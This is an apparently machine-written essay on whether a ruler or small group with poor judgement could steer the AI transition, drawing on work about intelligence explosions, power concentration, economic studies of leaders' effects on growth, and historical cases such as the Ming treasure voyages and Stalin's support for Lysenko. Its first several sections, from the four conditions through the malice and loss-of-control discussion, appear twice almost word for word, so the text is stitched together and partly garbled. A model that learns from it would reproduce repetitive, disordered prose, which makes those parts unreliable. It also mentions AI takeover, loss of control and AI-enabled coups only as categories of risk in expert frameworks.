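# Could a Dictator or a Small Group with Poor Judgement Decide the Course of a Transformative Technology?

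## The claim and what would have to be true

A transformative technology transition is a period in which a new technology changes the economy and the distribution of power about as much as the industrial revolution did. Steam power and factory production took several generations to do that. Many researchers now expect artificial intelligence (AI) to cause another such transition, perhaps a much faster one, and they call systems capable of this *transformative AI*.

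Millions of people take part in a change of that size, but a handful of choices within it could matter far more than the rest: whether to build a dangerous system, say, or who may use it. Some of those choices may fall to one ruler, one company head or a small committee. Hence the worry that the bad judgement of a very few people could be enough to send the whole transition wrong. That worry is well founded only if four conditions hold together:

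1. A few people hold a decision that matters.
2. They judge it badly.
3. Nobody corrects them in time.
4. The effects are large and lasting.

The first of these has two parts. One is concentration of decision-making, the degree to which a few people can make a consequential choice that no one else can overrule. The other is the effect of that choice. A person or group is a *decisive actor* only if a different choice would have led to a different outcome. A president who signs an order is not decisive in this sense if any plausible successor would have signed it, or if a rival state would have matched it within the year, even if he made the decision alone.

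Poor judgement means a tendency to make choices that serve one's own aims badly, through error, overconfidence or bad information. Correction can come from a court, a rival or an adviser, or from the decision-makers themselves reconsidering, but it has to come before the damage becomes hard to undo. The worst case is lock-in, where a state of affairs, such as a regime or a set of values, becomes very hard to change for a very long time.

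### Why speed matters

Much of the recent concern starts from the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and each generation helps to build a better one, faster than before. Such a feedback loop need not sustain itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, observe that the first successful office photocopier must also have sped up research into photocopiers, but the effect faded almost at once. For the loop to continue, each doubling of research effort has to at least double software performance, over many doublings. They think there is a roughly even chance that AI research would meet this condition. Even without the loop, they expect AI to produce a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years if companies keep scaling it up.

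Human deliberation would not speed up to match. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by imagining the years from 1925 to 2025 at ten times the speed. The Cuban missile crisis then lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a decision forced within twenty-four hours would have been quite different and much riskier. One participant's recollection is not enough to show that leaders generally make worse decisions when hurried. The thought experiment is more persuasive about the difficulty of correcting mistakes, because courts, parliaments and elections would mostly keep their old schedules while mistakes arrived faster.

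MacAskill and Moorhouse use the name *grand challenges* for developments that would raise consequential, hard-to-reverse decisions in rapid succession. Their examples include new weapons of mass destruction, AI-enabled autocracies, races for resources in space and the treatment of digital beings. They also give an exact threshold. A development counts as a grand challenge if decisions about handling it change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1 per cent of a fixed distance, namely the difference in value between immediate, painless human extinction and a civilisation of perfectly moral people who work together for the best outcome:

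|change in expected value| ÷ (value of best civilisation − value of extinction) ≥ 0.001

A technology that might let a totalitarian regime permanently seize 1 per cent of all resources could qualify. So could a stable world dictatorship, even if there were a very small chance that a revolution would topple it.

The threshold for a grand challenge measures only how much depends on a decision, so a challenge that two hundred governments settle by treaty can still meet it. The claim that a few people could decide the outcome needs a separate argument from MacAskill and Moorhouse, that AI could concentrate power in a single country, a single company or even one person. They also want the people who lead governments and AI companies through the period to be competent, humble and emotionally stable, which makes sense only if a leader's judgement can alter the result.

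### Malice and loss of control

Boaz Barak (2026), in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, sorts the ways AI could turn out very badly into categories that include catastrophic misuse, loss of control to AI systems, and the concentration of power among a few humans. MacAskill and Moorhouse likewise distinguish AI takeover from human takeover. Neither scheme has a separate category for poor judgement. I think this is right, because poor judgement can help cause any of these outcomes.

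## The claim and what would have to be true

A transformative technology transition is a period in which a new technology changes the economy and the distribution of power about as much as the industrial revolution did. Steam power and factory production took several generations to do that. Many researchers expect artificial intelligence (AI) to cause another such transition, perhaps a much quicker one, and call systems capable of it *transformative AI*.

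Millions of people take part in a change of that size, but a handful of choices within it could matter far more than the rest: whether to build a dangerous system, say, or who may use it. Some of those choices may fall to one ruler, one company head or a small committee. Hence the worry that the bad judgement of a very few people could be enough to send the whole transition wrong. That worry is well founded only if four conditions hold together:

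1. A few people hold a decision that matters.
2. They judge it badly.
3. Nobody corrects them in time.
4. The effects are large and lasting.

The first of these has two parts. One is concentration of decision-making, the degree to which a few people can make a consequential choice that no one else can overrule. The other is the effect of that choice. A person or group is a *decisive actor* only if a different choice would have led to a different outcome. A president who signs an order that any plausible successor would have signed, or that a rival state would have matched within the year, is not decisive in this sense, even if he made the decision alone.

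Poor judgement means a tendency to make choices that serve one's own aims badly, because of error, overconfidence or bad information. Correction can come from a court, a rival, an adviser or the same people reconsidering, but it has to come before the damage becomes hard to undo. The worst case is lock-in, where a state of affairs, such as a regime or a set of values, becomes very hard to change for a very long time.

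### Why speed matters

Much of the recent concern starts from the idea of an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems take over AI research and each generation helps to build a better one faster. Speeding up research need not start such a loop. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) observe that the first successful office photocopier must also have sped up research into photocopiers, but the effect faded almost at once. The loop sustains itself only if each doubling of research effort yields at least a doubling of software performance, over many doublings. They think there is a roughly even chance that AI research would meet this condition. Even without the loop, they expect AI to produce a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years if companies keep scaling it up.

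Human deliberation would not speed up to match. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis then lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a decision forced within twenty-four hours would have been quite different and much riskier. His recollection alone does not establish that hurried leaders generally choose worse. The thought experiment is more persuasive about correcting mistakes, since courts, parliaments and elections would mostly keep their old schedules while mistakes happened faster.

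MacAskill and Moorhouse use the name *grand challenges* for developments that would raise consequential, hard-to-reverse decisions in rapid succession. Their examples include new weapons of mass destruction, AI-enabled autocracies, races for resources in space and the treatment of digital beings. They also give an exact threshold. A development counts as a grand challenge if decisions about handling it change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1 per cent of a fixed distance, namely the difference in value between immediate, painless human extinction and a civilisation of perfectly moral people who work together for the best outcome:

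|change in expected value| ÷ (value of best civilisation − value of extinction) ≥ 0.001

A technology that might let a totalitarian regime permanently seize 1 per cent of all resources could qualify. So could a stable world dictatorship that a very unlikely revolution might still topple.

The threshold for a grand challenge depends on how much is at stake in a decision, not on how many people make it. A challenge that meets the threshold still counts if two hundred governments settle it by treaty. The idea that a few people could decide the outcome rests on a separate argument by MacAskill and Moorhouse, that AI could concentrate power in a single country, a single company or even one person. They also want the people who lead governments and AI companies through the period to be competent, humble and emotionally stable, which makes sense only if a leader's judgement can change the result.

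### Malice and loss of control

Boaz Barak (2026), in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, sorts the ways AI could turn out very badly into categories that include catastrophic misuse, loss of control to AI systems, and the concentration of power among a few humans. MacAskill and Moorhouse also distinguish AI takeover from human takeover. Poor judgement is not a separate category in either scheme because it can help cause any of these outcomes.

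A dictator who wants to rule forever might build an automated police force. If it keeps him in power, he has judged well by his own aims, and the harm comes from malice. He has judged badly if the machines overthrow him, and the loss of control then harms everyone else too. A well-meaning company head who misreads a safety test could cause the same loss of control. The distinction between malice and poor judgement matters because the remedies differ. Better advice helps an error-prone ruler but makes a malicious one more dangerous.

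The line between judgement and aims can blur, particularly for a sole ruler with an AI adviser. One writer on the forum LessWrong expects most people, after enough reflection, to end up with roughly libertarian and utilitarian values. *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few* replies that the adviser could just as well tell the ruler, truthfully, that Confucianism or Scientology would make him happier. Neither side can cite an actual ruler as an example. But if the reply might be right, "one's own aims" should mean the aims a person held when making the decision. Otherwise, almost any decision could later count as good judgement.

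### Starting, stopping and steering

"Deciding the course" of a technology can mean starting it, stopping it or steering it, and each requires something very different from the decision-maker.

Starting is the easiest to do alone. If ten companies could each release a dangerous system, only one has to do it, and it is likely to be the one that most underestimates the danger. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Often, though, whoever starts changes only the date, because someone else would have started a little later. Whether the date matters depends on the technology. In *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)*, Holden Karnofsky supposes that AI could compress hundreds of years of scientific advance into a few months. A country with a lead of a few months would then be, in effect, hundreds of years ahead of the others.

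Stopping a technology requires power over everyone who might continue developing it. A ruler can close the laboratories in one country without stopping the technology, because the work moves elsewhere or a rival continues it. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly argue that, without international agreement, regulation meant to slow AI down could simply give an advantage to the countries that ignore it.

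Steering lies somewhere between the two. It covers the order in which applications arrive, who gets access, and what the systems will refuse to do. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of an AI instructed both to obey the US Constitution and to follow the president's orders. Somebody has to decide in advance what it does when these conflict, and a small team inside one company could make that decision even if it couldn't start or stop the technology. A ruler's judgement can therefore matter even if the ruler can't halt AI.

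### The conditions as a product

The chance that all four conditions hold is a product of four probabilities, in which the vertical bar means "given that":

P(few hold it) × P(they misjudge it | few hold it) × P(no timely correction | the first two) × P(large and lasting effects | the first three)

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a few people hold the decision, a 30 per cent chance that such people misjudge it, a 50 per cent chance that nobody then corrects them in time, and a 50 per cent chance that the uncorrected mistake has large and lasting effects. The chance of all four is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0225, or 2.25 per cent.

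Each factor has to be conditional on the earlier ones, because a world in which a few people hold the decision may differ from the average world in other ways. The people who seize power may judge worse than average, perhaps because overconfidence helped them seize it. If 60 per cent of them would misjudge the decision, the product doubles to 4.5 per cent. But a worried public could instead hand the decision to unusually careful people. The chance of correction also depends on the earlier conditions. Suppose that in ordinary politics only 20 per cent of serious mistakes escape correction in time. Using that figure would give a product of 0.9 per cent, but it would be wrong to use it, because ordinary politics has many people who can overrule one another, and under the first condition they no longer can.

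The result is also very sensitive to small errors in the guesses. In the original example, the true answer is about 11 per cent if every guess is too low by a factor of 1.5, and about 0.4 per cent if every guess is too high by the same factor. Multiplying the guesses is therefore more useful for finding where people disagree than for settling the disagreement.

The 2.25 per cent figure also covers only one decision, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect many. If there are ten decisions, each with an independent 2.25 per cent risk, the chance that at least one goes wrong in this way is 1 − 0.9775¹⁰, or about 20 per cent. If the ten outcomes are perfectly correlated, the chance stays at 2.25 per cent. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect some correlation, because a society that uses AI to reason better will also handle other challenges better. This suggests that the chance lies between the two figures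 and that failures would tend to occur together.

### Would a good leader be enough?

One response is to accept that a few people will make the important decisions and to try to ensure that they are the right people. Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, has some sympathy with this. The two broad ideas he feels most confident in are that good decision-makers should make the key decisions and that it would be bad for AI systems to defeat humanity. But he finds it hard to tell who the good decision-makers are. He has watched rival developers each justify their haste by the need to get there before the other, and he thinks that people's present conduct mostly fails to show what they would do with enormous power. The best test he can offer is whether they will damage their own chance of leading to lower the risk for everyone. He also thinks the question of who leads is overrated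 compared with the danger of AI systems that pursue their own aims.

President Trump has put the case for relying on a good leader more bluntly. On 14 September 2026 he wrote that the only control AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Scribner, 2026, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*). He added that the federal government already has "tremendous criminal and regulatory power" over AI companies (Scripps News, *Trump downplays need for AI guardrails as industry leaders call for regulation*). That power may well restrain a reckless company, but it does nothing to correct a president who uses it badly, so the claim depends entirely on the president's judgement.

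Even if that judgement were excellent, a sole decision-maker would still be a single point of failure. Leaders fall ill and lose office. The more a post controls, the more reason rivals have to capture it or threaten its holder, and one person is easier to coerce or bribe than a large organisation. A wise ruler therefore makes a misjudgement less likely today but doesn't guarantee who will make the next decision.

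Two of the more fundamental objections, both listed in *Extreme power concentration* by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, are that power might stay distributed by default, and that the future might be all right even if it did not. Against the first, *AI-Enabled Coups*, by the research organisation Forethought, notes that a few organisations, led by a small number of people, already do all frontier AI development. This shows concentration within the industry, which is still some way short of power over everyone else. Karnofsky gives some support to the second objection. He thinks advanced technology might let a ruler give everybody freedom and wealth while giving up little, but he adds that the person in charge might be "crazy or horrible".

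Things could also go wrong without a decisive actor. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a process in which AI gradually replaces human labour and thought, weakening voting, consumer choice and the other means by which people influence the economy and the state. Barak guesses that a bad outcome would be a "hot mess" of many causes, and he compares it to the First World War, which no party intended to become a four-year global conflict. Yet in his scenario, job losses, a terrorist attack and a secret arms race end with one side tempted to strike first, and presumably a few people would give that order. Many causes can together produce a moment when a few people's judgement is decisive, so Barak's guess counts more against the idea that bad leadership is the whole explanation than against the idea that it is part of one.

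### Carlyle against Tolstoy and Marx

The disagreement is much older than AI. In his 1840 lectures, published as *On Heroes, Hero-Worship, and the Heroic in History*, Thomas Carlyle treated the history of the world as, at bottom, the biography of great men. People who worry about a leader's poor judgement share Carlyle's view that individuals can shape an age, but not his admiration for them, because someone with that much influence could presumably also do great harm.

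Leo Tolstoy thought this an illusion. In *War and Peace* he claims that Napoleon's troops carried out none of his orders for the battle of Borodino, and that historians credit commanders with causing events they merely accompanied. His better argument is that Napoleon depended on his soldiers' consent, because there would have been no war if thousands of them had refused to serve, though one corporal's refusal would have made no difference. Karl Marx, in *The Eighteenth Brumaire of Louis Bonaparte* (1852), held that people make their own history, but in circumstances they inherit and do not choose. In an 1871 letter he conceded that accidents, such as the character of a movement's first leaders, can speed up or delay events. This was a minor concession for Marx, but it becomes a major one if Karnofsky is right about how much difference a few months' lead could make.

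Tolstoy's argument from consent is harder to answer, at least for the past. But it depends on rulers needing the cooperation of people such as corporals. An AI-enabled coup would remove that need, because it is an illegitimate seizure of power in which AI systems do the work that once required many human supporters. How much leaders mattered while they still depended on other people is partly an empirical question, which the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken tested by looking at what happened to countries whose leaders died in office.

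## How much national leaders change their countries' fortunes

A leader effect is the part of a country's or company's results that changes when its leader changes and all else stays the same. For countries, economists usually measure it with economic growth, because growth figures go back many decades. Simply comparing growth under one leader with growth under the next is misleading, because growth also helps determine who leads. In *Leaders*, a lecture for economics students, Olken gives the example of presidents, who are more likely to lose elections when the economy is doing badly. Suppose a president loses office because of a slump and the economy then recovers, as economies usually do. His successor will look like the better manager even if he did nothing to cause the recovery.

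The ideal experiment would replace leaders at random. Nobody can run it, but a sudden death in office comes fairly close.

### Deaths in office as a natural experiment

*Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) covers 1,108 leaders of 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, of whom 105 died in office. Jones and Olken studied the 28 assassinations separately, because changes in the country may have prompted the killings. The other 77 leaders died of illness or in accidents. Harold Holt of Australia, for example, drowned while skin-diving. For 57 of these 77 deaths, the growth data allowed a clean comparison. Those 57 leaders were about eight years older than the typical leader but otherwise broadly similar, and growth in the previous year did not predict when a leader would die.

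Their main test works as follows:

1. Take a country's average annual growth in the five years before the death and in the five years after it, leaving out the year of the death itself.
2. Subtract the first average from the second.
3. Square this change, so that improvements and declines both count, and divide it by the squared change that the country's ordinary ups and downs would produce on average.
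4. Average the result over all the deaths.

In symbols, with Z deaths, T = 5 years and σ² for the normal year-to-year variance of growth in each country:

J = (1/Z) × Σ (growth after − growth before)² ÷ (2σ²/T)

If leaders made no difference, J would be about 1. Jones and Olken found 1.31, so growth changed more around these deaths than it normally does. If leaders made no difference, chance would produce a J this high about 6 per cent of the time, so this result alone is only moderately strong evidence. Their second test gives stronger evidence. It ranks the change in growth around each death against the changes around other years in the same country, and chance would produce its result less than 2 per cent of the time. As a check, they pretended that every leader had died five or six years earlier, and the effect disappeared.

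To turn J into an amount of growth, they attributed the extra variation to differences between the dead leaders and their successors. The yearly standard deviation of growth in these countries was about 6 percentage points, so the size of the leader effect is roughly √(0.06² × 0.31 ÷ 5), or 0.015. A leader one standard deviation better than average (better than about 84 per cent of leaders, on a bell curve) therefore adds about 1.5 percentage points to growth each year. After nine years the country would be about 14 per cent richer than under an average leader. The calculation assumes that a leader's quality is unrelated to his predecessor's. If successors tend to resemble the people they replace, the true effect is larger, because each death then changes the quality of leadership less.

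Some leaders raised growth and others lowered it. Growth in Mozambique averaged −7.7 per cent a year under Samora Machel and 2.4 per cent after he died in a plane crash in 1986. Across all 57 leaders' deaths, however, the average change in growth was almost exactly zero.

One weakness of evidence from leaders' deaths is that a death can change more than who leads the country. Rizio and Skali (2020), in *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?*, report that Spain scored −7 on the Polity scale, which runs from −10 (most autocratic) to +10 (most democratic), until Franco died in 1975, and had reached +10 by 1982. Any change in Spanish growth after 1975 therefore combines the effects of Franco's death and the end of his regime. If the regime lasted only because he did, it may be fair to attribute both effects to him, but that is a broader claim than saying his economic decisions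 mattered.

### Autocrats, democrats and the limits on their power

Jones and Olken next asked whether leaders matter more when fewer people can restrain them. They counted a country as an autocracy if its Polity score was 0 or below. For the 29 autocrats, J was 1.62, which implies that a one-standard-deviation difference in leader quality changes annual growth by about 2.1 percentage points. For the 22 democratic leaders, J was 1.00, the value expected if leaders made no difference.

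The table shows the results of the ranking test. The p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if leaders made no difference, so a lower value is stronger evidence of a leader effect.

| Leaders who died in office | Deaths | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| All | 57 | 0.017 |
| In power for at least two years | 47 | 0.004 |
| Autocrats | 29 | 0.040 |
| Democrats | 22 | 0.106 |
| Autocrats in countries without political parties | 9 | 0.001 |
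| Autocrats in countries with political parties | 15 | 0.602 |
| Autocrats who seized power | 13 | 0.118 |
| Autocrats who came to power in other ways | 13 | 0.152 |
| Leaders of the poorest third of countries | 15 | 0.264 |
| Leaders of the middle third | 24 | 0.096 |
| Leaders of the richest third | 15 | 0.042 |

The contrast between autocrats with and without parties is striking, and Jones and Olken found a similar one between autocrats with and without a legislature. But nine deaths is a small sample, and dividing 57 cases in this many ways will probably produce some contrasts by chance. The general pattern is more believable than any single row, because we would expect it if parties and legislatures can stop a leader from doing what he wants.

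The poorest countries are an exception, since most of their leaders were autocrats, yet leaders there had no detectable effect. Jones and Olken tentatively suggest that rulers of weak or failed states have little ability to influence anything. Even a ruler whom nobody can overrule may lack people who reliably carry out his orders.

The test for democracies included only 22 leaders' deaths, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. Later work, described below, suggests that democratic leaders do differ in their effects on growth, though probably by less than autocrats.

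Jones and Olken also looked for changes in policy after leaders died. Inflation shifted (p = 0.006), and the shift was clear for autocrats but not for democrats. This makes sense if many autocrats control their central banks. The evidence on government spending and trade was weak or mixed, and they found no unusual change in armed conflict (p = 0.715).

### Why it is hard to say which leaders matter

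Even when we know that leaders differ, it is hard to tell which ones are good. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) tried to estimate how much each national leader since 1950 contributed to economic growth. Of the 646 leaders who held office for at least three years and had complete growth figures, only 44, or about 7 per cent, had a contribution that they could distinguish from zero. Of these, 26 were positive and 18 negative.

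Their method comes from research on schoolteachers, where pupils' test scores are a similarly noisy sign of how good the teacher is. They begin with average growth during the leader's time in office and subtract regional growth in the same years, so that nobody gets credit for a boom across all of Asia. They then subtract part of the growth that the same country had under its other leaders. Finally, they shrink what remains towards zero, because some of it is probably luck. Leaving aside the adjustment for the country's other leaders, the fraction that survives the shrinking is:

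variance of leader quality ÷ (variance of leader quality + yearly noise variance ÷ years in office)

Suppose that an autocrat rules for five years and his country's growth beats the regional average by 4 percentage points a year. Easterly and Pennings estimate that, in autocracies, the standard deviation is 1.35 points for leader quality and 4.99 points for yearly noise. The share of the 4-point gap to credit to him is then 1.35² ÷ (1.35² + 4.99²/5), or about 0.27. The best estimate of his contribution is 1.1 points a year, with a 95 per cent range from about −1.2 to +3.3, so he may have harmed growth. His contribution would be distinguishable from zero only if his country beat the regional average by about 8.5 points a year over the five years.

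In an established democracy, where the noise is about half as large, 3.5 points a year would be enough. This is why autocrats are not over-represented among the 44 leaders with a clear effect. Leaders of autocracies make up 73 per cent of the sample but only 64 per cent of the 44. Easterly and Pennings count countries that have moved in and out of democracy as autocracies. Autocrats probably do vary more in quality, but their effects are harder to detect because growth in their countries is so erratic.

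Seretse Khama, the first president of Botswana, has the largest positive effect on the list of 44, as many development economists would have guessed. More surprisingly, Deng Xiaoping is missing, partly because Chinese growth figures are very noisy and partly because China also grew quickly under most of its other leaders. Eisenhower and Nixon are listed as bad for growth, in part because Europe was booming while they held office. Easterly and Pennings acknowledge that some of these placings would change with different comparison countries or data.

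They also used simulations, in which they knew the true answer, to measure the error from crediting a leader with the growth that happened under him. The typical error was 3.2 percentage points. Assuming that every leader was equally good gave an error of only 1.5 points, and the shrinkage method reduced it to about 1.3. This should discourage anyone who hopes to give a crucial decision to a leader with a proven record, because growth, the most visible part of that record, is worse than no information when taken at face value.

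This is consistent with Jones and Olken's findings, because they measured the extra variation across many cases, whereas Easterly and Pennings tried to pick out individual leaders. If 600 coins, many of them slightly bent, were tossed ten times each, the number of heads would vary more from coin to coin than it would with fair coins. That extra variation would show that some of the coins were bent, but seven heads from one coin would be very weak evidence about whether that coin was bent.

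The estimates of how much leaders vary are also close, at 1.3 points in Easterly and Pennings and 1.5 in Jones and Olken, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems. Easterly and Pennings infer leader quality from how much more years under the same leader resemble each other than years under different leaders. But years under the same leader are also close together in time, so a slump that happened to last as long as one presidency would look like the president's doing.

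Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, designed a test to deal with this problem. They measure how well the real sequence of leaders accounts for a country's growth, then shuffle the order of the leaders many times, keeping each leader's years together as a block. A long slump should fit the shuffled sequences about as well as the real one. But if leaders matter, the real dates on which they took over should fit the changes in growth better than the shuffled dates do. Berry and Fowler found that the real dates do fit better, especially in autocracies. A University of Chicago summary puts the effect at about 1.5 percentage points of growth for one standard deviation, the same as in Jones and Olken. The test uses all changes of leader, so it loses the randomness of deaths in office, but Berry and Fowler report simulations in which this made little practical difference. The best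 reason to believe that national leaders affect growth is that two quite different methods agree.

The same test gave different results for other kinds of leader. American state governors affected public finances and crime but not overall prosperity, and Berry and Fowler found no evidence that mayors had similar effects. They also found little evidence that chief executives influence how well their companies perform. The head of an AI company could still make a consequential decision about safety, since ordinary measures of company performance might not reflect it for years. But the finding is a reason not to assume that company heads matter simply because heads of state do.

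None of these results isolates the effect of a leader's judgement. The closest is a study by Timothy Besley and colleagues, which Berry and Fowler summarise. It extended the work on deaths in office and found that growth falls when a less educated leader replaces a more educated one, and rises when the reverse happens. But education is a crude measure of judgement, and many disastrous rulers have been well educated.

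### The benevolent autocrat

If autocrats have larger effects on growth, perhaps a country should look for a good one. Serious defenders of this idea argue that an elected government may spend on today's voters at the expense of roads and factories that would bring benefits later, while an autocrat can ignore those voters. The economist Mancur Olson argued that a ruler with a lasting stake in the economy has a selfish reason to make it grow. Admirers of autocratic rule usually cite Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore or Deng Xiaoping of China.

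Rizio and Skali tested how often such rulers appear, using 661 autocrats in a panel of 133 countries from 1858 to 2010. They counted any Polity score below 6 as autocracy, a broader definition than Jones and Olken's. For each autocrat, they tested whether growth during his rule was significantly above or below the average for all countries and years. If autocrats had no effect, about 2.5 per cent would fall in each group by chance. They found that 3.3 per cent were significantly above average, which is consistent with chance, but 6.8 per cent were significantly below it, more than chance would explain.

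Rizio and Skali then compared growth just before and just after these unusual autocrats took power. Growth fell by between 6.5 and 9.6 percentage points, depending on the calculation, when the bad ones took over, but did not rise significantly when the good ones did. They conclude that successful autocrats mostly benefited from growth that had started before they took power, and that autocrats affect growth only for the worse.

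The first half of this conclusion goes further than the data allow. Rizio and Skali's estimates of the improvement under good autocrats are all positive, from 2.8 to 6.1 points, but very imprecise. One typical estimate is compatible with anything from a loss of 2.6 points to a gain of 9.2, so the failure to detect a benefit is weak evidence that there is none. The fall in growth under bad autocrats is also partly a result of the method, because Rizio and Skali selected these rulers for having low growth in office.

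The comparison to average growth also has a problem. Rizio and Skali's main test does not adjust for permanent differences between countries, so an autocrat in a country that always grows slowly can count as harmful even if his predecessors did no better. The imbalance between good and bad autocrats remains when they allow each country its own time trend, which partly answers this objection. Easterly and Pennings, who compare leaders with others from the same country and region, found a much more even split, with 15 autocrats having clearly positive effects and 13 having clearly negative ones. But their method starts by assuming that good and bad leaders are equally common, so it may be biased towards balance.

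*Do Leaders Matter?*, a 2003 early draft of Jones and Olken's paper, reported that growth tends to improve substantially after an autocrat dies. In the 2005 version, the average improvement was only 0.4 percentage points a year, and Jones and Olken could not distinguish it from the 0.5-point decline after the death of a democratic leader.

The evidence that autocrats do more harm than good on average is suggestive, but the stronger claim that they never do good is unproven. Even the optimistic reading gives little reason to trust an unrestrained ruler. In a model by Timothy Besley and Masayuki Kudamatsu, which Rizio and Skali describe, autocracies grow well when insiders can remove a ruler who performs badly, because the ruler then has to govern well to stay in power. If successful autocracies work this way, some of the credit given to the ruler belongs to those insiders.

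Growth figures also don't show whether a leader had poor judgement or bad intentions. Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled Zaire from 1965 to 1997, amassed about $5 billion while income per person fell by more than half. He may have judged rather well by his own aims. Mao's Great Leap Forward is a better example of misjudgement, since the resulting famine presumably served none of his goals. In the growth figures, both men are leaders under whom the economy did badly. The studies therefore show how much harm a ruler can do, but not how much of it better advice would have prevented.

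### From growth to a single decision

Economic growth is a demanding test of a leader's influence because it also depends on the weather, foreign trade and the choices of millions of other people. A leader who can shift growth by a percentage point or two can presumably have a larger effect on something they control more directly, such as whether a government laboratory is allowed to build a weapon. The growth studies may therefore understate how much leaders matter for a single decision about technology.

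A leader's influence on rare events is harder to detect. Jones and Olken warn that armed conflicts may be too uncommon for their test to show whether leaders affect them. Suppose some leaders have a 1 per cent chance of starting a war each year and others a 2 per cent chance. Over five years in office, 55 leaders in the first group would start about three wars, and 55 in the second would start five or six. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size, so the test could miss a real doubling of the risk. Influence is even harder to detect in a decision that a country faces only once.

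Lasting effects are also hard to detect. If a leader sets his country on a course that his successors all follow, nothing changes when he dies, so Jones and Olken's test will show no leader effect. Easterly and Pennings concede that their method underestimates the effect of leaders such as Nelson Mandela and Deng, who may have changed their countries permanently. In the extreme case of lock-in, a ruler who fixed his country's institutions for centuries could look much the same in these data as one who had achieved nothing.

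The same is true of effects that spread across borders. Both studies remove worldwide ups and downs in growth to avoid crediting leaders with global booms. But if one leader's decision about a technology made every country richer or poorer, this adjustment would remove that effect too.

Finally, these studies compare a leader with other leaders of the same country, usually the successor. Whether a leader decides the course of a technology also depends on what rival countries would have done, which growth statistics don't measure. Finding out requires looking at particular decisions about technology and who else could have made them.

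## Technology decisions taken by one ruler or a few people

Five questions help compare past decisions about technology: who decided, what advice they rejected, what followed, how long the effects lasted, and what would probably have happened otherwise. The last is the hardest to answer because it concerns events that never took place, but without an answer nobody can tell whether the person who decided changed the outcome.

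Most of the cases here are famous because a ruler ignored advice or because millions of people suffered. They can show how one person's decision does harm, but not how often this happens. If rulers made 1,000 major decisions about technology and historians wrote books about only the five worst, those books would not show whether the other 995 went well or badly.

### The end of the Ming treasure voyages

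Between 1405 and 1433, China's Ming dynasty sent seven fleets into the Indian Ocean under the eunuch admiral Zheng He. A typical fleet carried more than 20,000 people, whereas Columbus crossed the Atlantic in 1492 with about 90. Then the voyages stopped. In the popular version of the story, an emperor turned his back on the sea and left the oceans to the Europeans. The real sequence was messier:

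- In 1421, lightning burned down three halls of the new palace in Beijing. The Yongle emperor, who had launched the voyages, took the fire as a warning from Heaven and invited criticism. His officials attacked the voyages, and he suspended them. He then imprisoned opponents of his projects, and early in 1424 he ordered another voyage.
- Yongle died six months later. His son, the Hongxi emperor, had relied heavily on the officials to gain the throne, and he promised to end the voyages in his first decree.
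- Hongxi died in 1425. His own son, the Xuande emperor, revived the voyages in 1430, just after the death of Xia Yuanji, the finance minister who had strongly opposed them.
- Xuande died in 1435 and left the throne to an eight-year-old. The officials who governed in the boy's name cancelled all further voyages, closed the naval offices, and broke up the seagoing ships or converted them into boats that could not sail the deep sea.

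Policy changed under each new emperor, so the emperors clearly had some influence on whether the fleets sailed. But a group of officials made the decision that lasted, and it lasted because they got rid of the ships and the organisation behind them. Some later emperors wanted to revive the voyages, but none succeeded.

Yongle's officials advised him to stop the voyages, and he refused. They complained that the voyages drained the treasury. The officials had to find the money for each fleet, but eunuchs loyal to the emperor controlled the goods that came back, so Yongle could spend the proceeds on his wars and his new capital without asking anyone. In 1436 officials gave a later emperor a fixed income instead, by converting 15 per cent of the empire's tax grain into silver for him. Some historians think this struggle over the budget was the main reason the voyages ended. Others stress the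 cost, or the Mongol threat on the northern border, which became acute when Mongols captured the emperor in 1449. On any of these explanations, the pressure to stop came from many people over decades, so it is doubtful that one better-advised emperor could have kept the fleets sailing for long.

It is also unclear how much China lost by ending the voyages. The fleets followed established routes, and nothing suggests that they were about to cross the Pacific or found colonies. Private merchants took over much of the overseas trade, mostly as smugglers, until the court legalised it in 1567. The officials could end the voyages, which only the state could pay for, but they and their successors couldn't stop merchants from trading overseas.

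### Stalin and Soviet genetics

Joseph Stalin's backing for Trofim Lysenko is a much clearer case of one man's decision. Lysenko was a Soviet agronomist who rejected genetics and claimed that plants could inherit traits their parents acquired from the environment. He promised new crop varieties in two or three years, while geneticists needed four or five.

*Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019) describes how Lysenko defeated the geneticists with Stalin's support. In October 1947 Lysenko wrote to Stalin asking for official measures against them. Stalin replied four days later that only Lysenko's school was scientific. He then reviewed Lysenko's opening speech for a week-long session of the Soviet academy of agricultural sciences (VASKhNIL), which began on 31 July 1948. According to *August 1948 Session of VASKhNIL*, Stalin deleted a whole section and replaced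 "bourgeois" science with "reactionary" science, because he rejected the idea that each social class has its own science. Lysenko ended the session by announcing that the party's Central Committee had approved his speech. From then on, nobody could criticise his theory without opposing the party.

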